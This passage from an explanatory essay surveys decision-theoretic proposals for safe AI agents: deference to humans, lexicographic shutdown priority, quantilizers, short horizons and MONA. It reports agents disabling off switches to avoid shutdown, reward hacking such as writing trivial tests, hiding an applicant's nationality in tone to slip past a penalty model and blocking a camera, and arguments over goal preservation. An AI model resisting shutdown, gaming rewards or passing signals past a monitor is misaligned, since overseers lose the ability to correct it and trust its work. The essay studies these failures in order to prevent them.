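Agents that follow other decision theories may refuse it too. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as some theories allow, may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Neth also mentions agents with imprecise probabilities, whose preferences are usually incomplete. Suppose the robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 is a range from 60% to 90% rather than a single number. With a perfect human, deferring beats acting at every confidence level in that range. With the human who errs a fifth of the time, deferring is better at 60%, by 4.16 to 2.8, but acting is better at 90%, by 8.2 to 7.04. The robot then has no settled preference between deferring and acting, so its preferences don't rule out acting without permission.

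Neth argues that it would not be enough for robots to defer nearly all the time, because a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common for anyone to assume failures will be rare. He also points out that the game was supposed to spare designers the task of writing down human preferences correctly. If the robot defers only when its initial beliefs about those preferences are reasonable, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Stronger assumptions about the robot would restore the proof, but fewer real systems would satisfy them.

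### Uncertainty, gaps and absolute priorities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) try to re-establish the guarantee under different assumptions. In their setup, the robot learns what the human wants from messages she sends in the form of choices between options. They prove that if she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she reasons imperfectly, it can do so only if it represents its own uncertainty about her preferences. A model that produces a single best guess of her utilities is like the robot that is certain of +10. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, however, as the 90% row of the table shows.

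People's preferences have gaps, and Benavoli and colleagues want AI systems to allow for them. When developers train language models on human judgements, they usually show an annotator two answers and ask which is better, with no option to say that the two can't be compared. Someone made to choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album may pick the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat one of those choices as a mistake and conclude that she is unreliable, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Thornley wants to put gaps in the agent's own preferences, so the two proposals are compatible but solve different problems.

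Benavoli and colleagues' argument for non-Archimedean utilities starts from shutdown. If a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task, her utility is a sum of two terms, one for each. They show that a robot with such a utility can't be both useful and safe to shut down. The value of shutting down has to depend on whether she has asked for it. Even then, a finite penalty for disobedience isn't enough, because a robot that loses 1,000 points for evading a shutdown order will still evade it for a task worth 1,001.

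They conclude that obedience should be infinitely more important than the task. This means giving up the Archimedean property, the numerical counterpart of the continuity axiom, under which enough of a lesser good can always outweigh a greater one. They replace it with a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares options by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Obeying and achieving nothing scores (1, 0), while evading shutdown and earning a million points scores (0, 1,000,000), so the robot obeys. The same method could give a developer's instructions priority over a user's.

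When outcomes are uncertain, strict priority means that even a one-in-a-billion chance of disobedience would outweigh any amount of useful work. The robot might spend all its time checking that it had understood its orders. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) addresses this with an absolutist agent, which has duties, such as not killing, that no benefit can outweigh. For each option, the agent multiplies the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability, adds up the results and rounds the total. It then chooses the option with the lowest rounded total, using ordinary expected value to break ties.

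If killing one person counts as −1 and the agent rounds expected values to the nearest hundredth, a drive to the shops with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone rounds to 0, and the agent may drive. The same chance of killing a billion people has an expected value of −100, so the agent refuses. Barrington prefers this to ignoring small probabilities altogether, which would treat the two risks alike. A series of small risks could still add up to a near-certain killing, so the rounding has to become stricter as the agent takes more risks.

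These agents can rank any two options, so their preferences are complete, but they still don't maximise expected value. Suppose an agent has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, and is holding a revolver with one loaded chamber in a hundred. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. If an empty one comes up, pulling it only frightens her. If the agent knows which kind of chamber has come up, it shouldn't pull in either case. If it doesn't know, the expected violation from pulling is −0.01. An agent that rounds to the nearest tenth treats this as 0, so it pulls because of the many lives it might save. This violates the independence axiom. Barrington argues that such agents would not behave irrationally as a result and would face no pressure from their environment to become expected-value maximisers.

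Barrington proposes two duties for an agent with a shutdown button: to obey when someone presses it, and not to interfere with the pressing. The second is necessary because an agent that only had to obey could stop people from pressing the button. This design doesn't need the delicate balancing of utility indifference. It also doesn't make the agent choose at random between short and long runs, so it avoids the drawback that Thorstad objects to. But the agent still prefers that nobody press the button. Barrington accepts that it will therefore look for loopholes in its duties, so its designers must specify those duties precisely and train them in successfully. Thornley's neutral agent has much less reason to look for loopholes, because it gains nothing by its own standards from making a longer run more likely.

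## Agents that optimise only so far

Thornley's neutral agent and Barrington's absolutist one have unusual preferences, but each still finds the best option by its own standards. No machine can do this exactly in a world of realistic size, because there are too many possible states to calculate over. The number of possible futures also grows exponentially with the length of the plan, as Levine notes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026).

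Even a small decision problem can have too many policies to compare one by one. Suppose an agent receives a yes-or-no signal and then makes a yes-or-no choice, ten times. Its policy has to specify a choice after each of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible sequences of signals, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, or about 10⁶¹⁶. The agent can avoid comparing them individually by working backwards from the last choice, but it still has to consider every sequence of signals, and each extra step roughly doubles their number.

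### How a limited agent might choose

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they look for a good enough option and stop when they find one. A satisficer can have a complete utility function, but uses it only to check whether an option clears a threshold.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian looked for the best program instead of the best action. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better. For a machine M and an environment E, it is the program l that maximises

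V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in E. Imagine a delivery robot with an eight-hour day. One program spends four hours computing the best route and then delivers two parcels an hour, for a total of 8. Another always drives to the nearest remaining address and delivers 1.5 parcels an hour, for a total of 12. If these are the only two programs, the second is bounded-optimal, although it contains no utilities at all. The utility function belongs to whoever compares the programs. On a machine eight times as fast, planning takes half an hour, and the first program wins by 15 parcels to 12.

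Exactly bounded-optimal programs are hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any program on the original machine once the problems are complex enough.

Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed to explain human thinking, keeps the utility function but subtracts a penalty for thinking. Suppose an agent searches through options whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and examining each one carries a penalty of 0.01. If the best option so far is worth x, examining another improves on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average, which exceeds the penalty only while x is below about 0.86. The agent should therefore take the first option worth more than 0.86. It behaves like one of Simon's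 satisficers, but its threshold comes from maximising value minus the total penalty. If the penalty for computing falls a hundredfold, the threshold rises to about 0.99.

Another model makes choice noisy, as with the noisy robot at the fork. In its general form, the agent starts from a reference distribution P₀, which gives the probability of each action a before any optimisation, and then chooses with probability

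P(a) = P₀(a) × e^(λU(a)) / Z

Here U(a) is the action's utility, λ is the strength of optimisation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When λ is 0 the agent follows the reference distribution, and as λ grows it approaches a maximiser. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that this rule is also the exact solution to the problem of maximising expected utility minus 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P₀. The KL divergence measures how far the agent has moved from the reference, and is the average of log(P(a)/P₀(a)) over the agent's choices. Developers use much the same objective when they train language models on human judgements, with the untuned model as P₀.

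### A good-enough plan can be extreme

These limits come from scarce computing power or noise. A designer could also impose a limit on purpose, hoping that an agent that settles for less than the best will avoid the strangest plans. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, whose utility function ignores market crashes.

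Suppose we make this system a satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected profit of at least $1 million. It could accept a cautious investment or a plan that earns billions by crashing the market, because the rule doesn't favour either. The system may happen to consider ordinary plans first, but then the order of its search protects people, rather than the threshold. It could also build a maximiser and put that in charge, since a maximiser would very probably earn the $1 million.

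*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses harmless once their harmlessness score reached −12, on a scale from −36 to 0. This supports using a cut-off for ordinary responses. But SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, and optimising one score strongly is likely to find unusual responses for which the other scores are wrong.

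### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule called quantilization that limits extreme plans. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets it out, the quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability D(a)/q and any other with probability 0, apart from an adjustment for an action on the boundary. No action is ever more than 1/q times as likely as before. So if c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking it, then

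Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

If a human trader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 100 chance. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on harm achieves higher expected utility.

The table compares the rules in the worst case, where the crash is the most profitable plan. For noisy choice, λ is 1 and every other plan has the same utility.

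| Rule | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Copy the trader | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% |
| Noisy choice, crash plan better by 5 | 1.5% |
| Noisy choice, crash plan better by 10 | 69% |
| Satisficer | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Maximiser | 100% |

With noisy choice, the chance of a crash depends on how good the plan looks, and a large enough error in the utility function makes the crash almost certain. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so the size of the error doesn't matter.

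An online essay, *When to use quantilization*, explains how the best q depends on the task. Lowering q raises the explicit score but also increases the possible hidden loss. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the trusted distribution, and the hidden loss averages k. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer is sure of an expected result of at least

1 − q/2 − k/q

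This guarantee is highest when q = √(2k). For k = 0.0002, the best q is 0.02 and the guarantee is 0.98, compared with about 0.5 for copying the human. For k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee falls to 0.8. Once k reaches 0.5, copying is best. A designer can't make this calculation without knowing k, which is the average of a loss that nobody has managed to write down.

### Where the guarantee breaks

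The calculation also assumes that hidden effects are never good. Suppose half of a person's actions have hidden benefits worth 10 and the other half have hidden harms worth 10, so that they cancel out on average. If the utility function ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. The cap on harm still holds, since expected harm has only doubled from 5 to 10, but there are no longer any benefits to offset it. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only copying the demonstrations gives any guarantee.

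Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. The quantilizers did better than maximisers, which gamed the reward in all three. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at making a one-legged robot hop forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

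Repeated decisions cause a different problem. A 1% risk of a crash at each decision becomes a 63% risk over a hundred independent decisions, while the human trader's risk over the same number is about 1%. The cap weakens further if the harm takes several steps. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the person's chance of causing it is 1 in a billion. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step could take each action with a probability of 1 in 10, so its chance is up to 1 in 1,000, a million times the person's.

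Quantilizing over whole plans restores the cap and keeps the chance below 1 in 10 million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for choosing a whole policy this way, in the same kind of decision process that the power-seeking theorems use. It treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward function. Designers would still need a distribution of whole plans that they trust, and there are fewer human examples to base it on as the plans get longer.

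*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely safe. It then asks where such distributions come from. In practice, developers would get one by training a model to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this may not be good enough. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that the person it imitates would never take, so it gives them some probability, which an optimiser can exploit.

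Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no real computer could run. After an unprecedented event, there is always a nearly optimal policy with a small total KL divergence from this imitator. The bound on this divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can describe the utility function and the event. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

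Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student, played by the original model, gave cheerful replies. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model over the conversation. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, since a language model that has seen a few silent turns predicts more of them. With a limit of 10, the agent partly succeeded in doing the same.

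A quantilizer's KL divergence from its trusted distribution is at most ln(1/q), so a KL budget of 10 corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has such a silent teacher. The only harm here is bad teaching, but the example shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator while doing something that the people it imitates would hardly ever do. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it, and asks for help when these probabilities add up to less than 1. In theory this fixes the problem, but nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator's probabilities efficiently.

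There is also pressure to replace quantilizers with something stronger. A quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximiser if people almost never build them, which is an advantage over a satisficer. But if the trusted distribution describes the work of AI engineers, launching a powerful new agent may be an ordinary action. Developers also have reasons to loosen the limit by lowering q. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score from 0.95 to 0.995 but makes the cap on harm ten times as high. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since finding an action in the top 1% takes about a hundred samples.

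### Limited optimisation in language models

Developers already use something close to a quantilizer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and a reward model, usually a network trained to predict human judgements, picks the one with the highest score. A response can be picked only if it is among the n, so its probability of being picked is at most n times its probability in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

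Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the chosen response either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once as n, the number of responses to choose from, grows. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. In one test, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the reward model wrong about its top-scoring responses. Even when it was wrong about only the top 5%, choosing among the n responses with some randomness gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top scorer, once n reached about 50. Setting the right amount of randomness requires true scores for a sample of responses. These are easy enough to get for chat, but would be much harder to get for plans that people can't evaluate.

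Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical point, and offer an algorithm that avoids this. The algorithm's penalty grows with the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, whereas the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new algorithm's accuracy levelled off.

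The KL penalty's weakness is clearest when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose a worthless response has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ and the reward model mistakenly gives it a billion points. A policy that produces this response one time in a thousand gains a million points on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.03. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge ones aren't rare enough, some policies get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, for which the penalty works. Even in the heavy-tailed case, their result is that the optimisation is wasted, which is much less serious than a catastrophe.

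Making an agent's choices random seems to help even less when they aren't drawn from a trusted distribution. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play small grid games in which the visible reward differs from what the designers want. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow to collect points instead of completing laps. The prompts didn't explain the goal, which accounts for part of the failure. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its score for the intended task rose from −9 to 22, though a version with extended reasoning scored 48 without being told. Training smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward widened the gap between visible and intended performance, and adding a bonus for keeping choices random did not close it.

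### Do the dangerous incentives go away?

Bounded-optimal and resource-rational agents have the same incentives as expected-utility maximisers but act on them less well. In Omohundro's chess example, a robot expects to win 99 games if it disables its off switch and 95 if it doesn't. A resource-rational version would leave the switch alone only if working out how to disable it took computation worth more than four games. A faster computer removes that protection. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 games could disable the switch or leave it alone, while one with a threshold of 97 has to disable it.

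Whether a quantilizer avoids shutdown depends on its trusted distribution and on q. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the decision rules that their power-seeking results cover. Suppose the robot at the fork has q = 0.5 and a reward function that ranks the off state below all three rooms. If the trusted distribution gives each of the four end states a probability of 25%, the robot picks one of the two best rooms and never switches off. If the distribution comes from operators who accept shutdown 97% of the time and choose each room 1% of the time, the robot switches off 94% of the time. But with the same operators and q = 0.01, it always goes to the best room, because that room alone fills the top 1%.

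## Agents that look only a short way ahead

Quantilizers limit how hard an agent searches for the best option. A designer could instead leave the search unrestricted but limit how far ahead the agent looks. The chess robot, for example, leaves its off switch alone if it looks no further than the next game. Gathering resources and resisting shutdown usually set an agent back at first and benefit it later. Much of the risk argument therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

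### When waiting pays

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Alternatively, it can spend ten steps gathering resources, earning nothing in that time, and then earn 3 at every step for ever. With a discount factor γ, working from the start is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and gathering resources first is worth

3γ¹⁰ + 3γ¹¹ + … = 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ)

The second plan, gathering resources first, is better when 3γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, so γ must exceed (1/3)^(1/10), or about 0.896. With γ = 0.85, gathering resources first is worth 3.9 and working from the start is worth 6.7. With γ = 0.99, gathering first is worth 271 and working from the start is worth 100. An agent with a fixed cut-off instead of a discount factor would prefer the second plan only if it counted more than 15 steps.

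Slower investments require a higher γ. If the preparation lasted 100 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.989. How far ahead the agent looks also depends on the length of a step. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives a reward 30 steps away about three quarters of its full weight. Those 30 steps are a month if each step is a day, but half a minute if each step is a second.

The same calculation applies to shutdown. Omohundro's chess robot has to give up one game to remove a 5% risk of being switched off. If it discounts each later game by a further factor of γ, it disables the switch only when γ is above about 0.95. With γ = 0.9, leaving the switch alone is worth about 9.5 games and disabling it about 9.

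This is why results about power-seeking often assume a patient agent. Turner and colleagues' result for the robot at the fork applies in the limit as γ approaches 1, and Krakovna and Kramar's requires γ to be high enough. But a short horizon gives no protection when the agent can resist quickly and without giving anything up. If disabling the switch took no time, even the robot that counts only the next game would disable it, because doing so would raise its chance of playing that game from 95% to 100%.

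### Three things called a horizon

In these examples a single number determines how far ahead the agent looks. For trained AI systems, "horizon" can mean three different things. The training horizon is how long after an action a reward can come and still count in the action's favour during training, and developers set it with γ or a cut-off. The reach of a system's aims is how far into the future it cares about results once it is in use. Task length is how long a piece of work it can complete. The risk argument depends mainly on the reach of the system's aims, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

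A short training horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted aims. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models trained only to predict the next fragment of text can still write coherent paragraphs. A model could also pick up long-run aims from the people whose writing it learned to imitate. If acting on such an aim earned high reward at every step, training that rewarded each step separately would not remove it.

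An agent doesn't need long-run aims to complete a long task. For example, a programming agent could work for ten hours by repeatedly choosing a sensible next action, without caring about anything that happens after the program runs correctly.

Researchers can investigate how far ahead a model's aims reach by asking it to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, using a questionnaire designed for people. Psychologists usually model human answers by valuing a reward r after a delay of t days at r/(1 + kt), where a higher k means less patience. In the comparison group of people, k was about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 now. For the small language models, k was below 0.005, so the same $100 was worth at least $87.

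The models' patience was unstable, however. When allowed to reason in writing before answering, a model with four billion parameters became more impatient, while one with eight billion became more patient. In another test, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. It chose the later payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models in this test, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the payment that met the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases.

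Answers to hypothetical questions about money suggest that small models have no single discount factor that a risk analyst could look up, though they don't show what a system would pursue over years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that they could make Qwen3-4B favour long-term options by altering its internal activity as it ran. This raised the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times. Stronger interventions made its writing worse. They regard this as suggestive evidence that developers could control a model's patience directly instead of leaving it to training.

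### Rewarding one step at a time

The training horizon is much easier to control. A Google DeepMind team that includes Rohin Shah proposes a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to address reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, none of which would be enough alone, and people may not recognise these hacks even when they see them.

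Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to high total reward, however indirectly. MONA trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on, made without seeing what the agent's action leads to. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the current action at all, as if γ were 0.

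In the earlier example, an agent trained in this way would never gather resources without approval, because gathering them gives a reward of 0 at the first step and working gives 1. If the overseer saw why gathering resources was worthwhile and gave it 2 points more approval than working, the agent would do it. The agent would learn far-sighted plans that make sense to the overseer, but would have no incentive to discover others.

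Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state and reward its action immediately produces and the approval it receives. A MONA agent could therefore still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current action, but not from setting up an opportunity to cheat later.

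The team compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same easy test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. MONA scored lower on the reward used in training but higher on a separate set of good tests.

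In the second setting, a model handled simulated loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. Another model penalised any hint of nationality. In the rigged data, the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

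The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. Both almost completely avoided the penalty. The ordinary agent had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's job as stable, but recommended checking the employment history of an English teacher whose application was otherwise identical. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

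The third setting was a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole for 1 point each. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives percentages from the original team's published data for a neural-network version and adds a pilot in which the overseer is a trained model.

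| Training method | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best pilot run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The absence of cheating in the pilot is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe. The best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes its low score to too little training. An agent that seldom completes the task has also had little opportunity to learn to cheat. The original result is stronger, because MONA training made an agent that always cheated unlearn the cheat, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering it.

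### The price of approval

MONA depends on the overseer judging an action by its prospects, before seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan experiment by giving the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and using the result of its decision as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the fixed model. At the extreme, an overseer who rewarded each action by the final outcome would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

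This limits what a MONA agent can learn. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have approved of it. But they also prove that a MONA agent will do at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well the expert would do from each position. The agent can outperform the expert by choosing better among positions that the expert can evaluate.

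MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which could severely restrict a system that can do a great deal in one step.

Developers can set an agent's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, anywhere between those of MONA and ordinary training. In the grid, agents with poor approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a horizon brought the cheating back. A shorter horizon is not always safer or less effective. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case where an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third. A short-sighted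 agent can also take the first step of a cheat by chance and then exploit it, although the team considers this much less dangerous than deliberate planning.

The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems, where developers can usually detect and correct cheating. It predicts that MONA will become useful when overseers can no longer rely on noticing what has gone wrong. Until then, developers who want the best measured performance have a reason to train over longer horizons.

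### Would a rational agent protect its goal?

Looking ahead also matters for goal preservation, one of the means that Bostrom expects very different agents to find useful. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument. If a system fixed on maximising its utility function can foresee that an action will change that function, it won't take it, because it would then stop maximising the original one.

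*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She hasn't failed at her goal on Monday, because nobody has offered her any cake, and by Tuesday she no longer has the goal. So she never fails to take a means required by a goal she has at the time.

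The obvious reply is that her mistake was to give up the goal. A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues this with a case adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and must keep the goal to make that happen.

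Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need, but make an exception when that means is having the goal itself. Marian will fail to paint the wall only after she has stopped wanting to, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time. The critic answers that neglecting a necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not you still have the goal when you fail. The critic seems right, since on the first day Marian has the goal and knows what it requires.

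Another critic says the argument fits only extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can choose between two actions that each produce 10 paperclips today, but one also changes its goal to making cakes. The actions are equally good if the agent counts only today's paperclips. But if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, and would make 10 a day for 100 days with its goal unchanged, then keeping the goal yields 1,000 paperclips and changing it yields 10.

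The calculation assumes that the agent judges the whole future by its present goal. Write V₀ for that goal, Vₜ for whatever goal it has at time t, and sₜ for the state of the world then. The agent could maximise either of these sums:

Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

An agent that maximises the first has a reason to protect its goal, while one that maximises the second would switch to an easily satisfied goal if it could. Southan rejects the charge of short-sightedness, saying that timing wasn't really the issue, and also denies that the argument depends on a particular utility function. Southan says the paper doesn't predict what agents will do and claims only that giving up a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful and rational.

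These concessions leave most of the risk argument intact, because it needs only a tendency to preserve goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory and finds this tendency even in agents whose desires are chosen at random. The classic expected-utility maximiser also has it, provided its present utility function covers the far future. But the dispute exposes an assumption about how an agent judges a future in which its goals have changed, and real systems may not satisfy it. Even if a system does, it has little reason to protect its goals if it looks only one step ahead.

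### How long a task AI agents can finish

Researchers regularly measure only one of the three horizons, task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, records how long human experts take, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The estimate is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance.

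In February 2026, METR's highest time-horizon estimate was 14 hours 30 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for GPT-4, from March 2023, was 4 minutes. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Models released since February often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The estimates depend heavily on the required success rate. At an 80% success rate, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1 hour 3 minutes. The estimates also rest on few long tasks. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and leading models could already complete many of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which is still few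 for measuring models near the top of the range.

These figures give the hours a human expert would need for the same tasks, so they don't measure how long the model works or how far ahead its aims reach. They do show that agents can increasingly carry out plans with many steps, so a system that did have long-run aims would be better able to act on them. But models also tend to behave less consistently over long runs, which may limit how steadily they could pursue such aims.

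An agent that cares only about finishing its current task can still have a reason to resist shutdown if the task is long. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operators will stop a 14-hour job halfway, and the agent could prevent this with a minute's work. It then has a reason to spend that minute. The reason disappears once the job is done, unless the agent, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, keeps checking that it has really finished.

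## Agents made of parts, and groups of agents

An agent with several aims may have a separate part for each, and a company or a team of AI systems has many members. The whole may violate the axioms even if every part or member satisfies them. The risk argument's assumption of a single agent can therefore fail within one machine as well as across several.

### Three voters and a veto

Suppose a booking system has three modules that vote on how its user should travel. One ranks the options by cost, one by speed and one by comfort. The only train is comfortable but very slow.

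| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Coach | Train | Plane |
| Speed | Plane | Coach | Train |
| Comfort | Train | Plane | Coach |

Each module's ranking is complete and transitive. But the coach beats the train, the train beats the plane, and the plane beats the coach, each by two votes to one. The system's preferences form a cycle, so a ticket seller could exploit the system as the dean exploited the professor, although each module would vote for only two of the three swaps. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

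Now suppose the system changes tickets only when no module objects. Each swap in the table has one module that objects to it, so the system keeps whatever ticket it has and nobody can money-pump it. It has no preference between plane and coach, and taking a pound off the coach fare doesn't create one, because the comfort module still objects. The system therefore has preferential gaps, and no utility function over tickets describes it.

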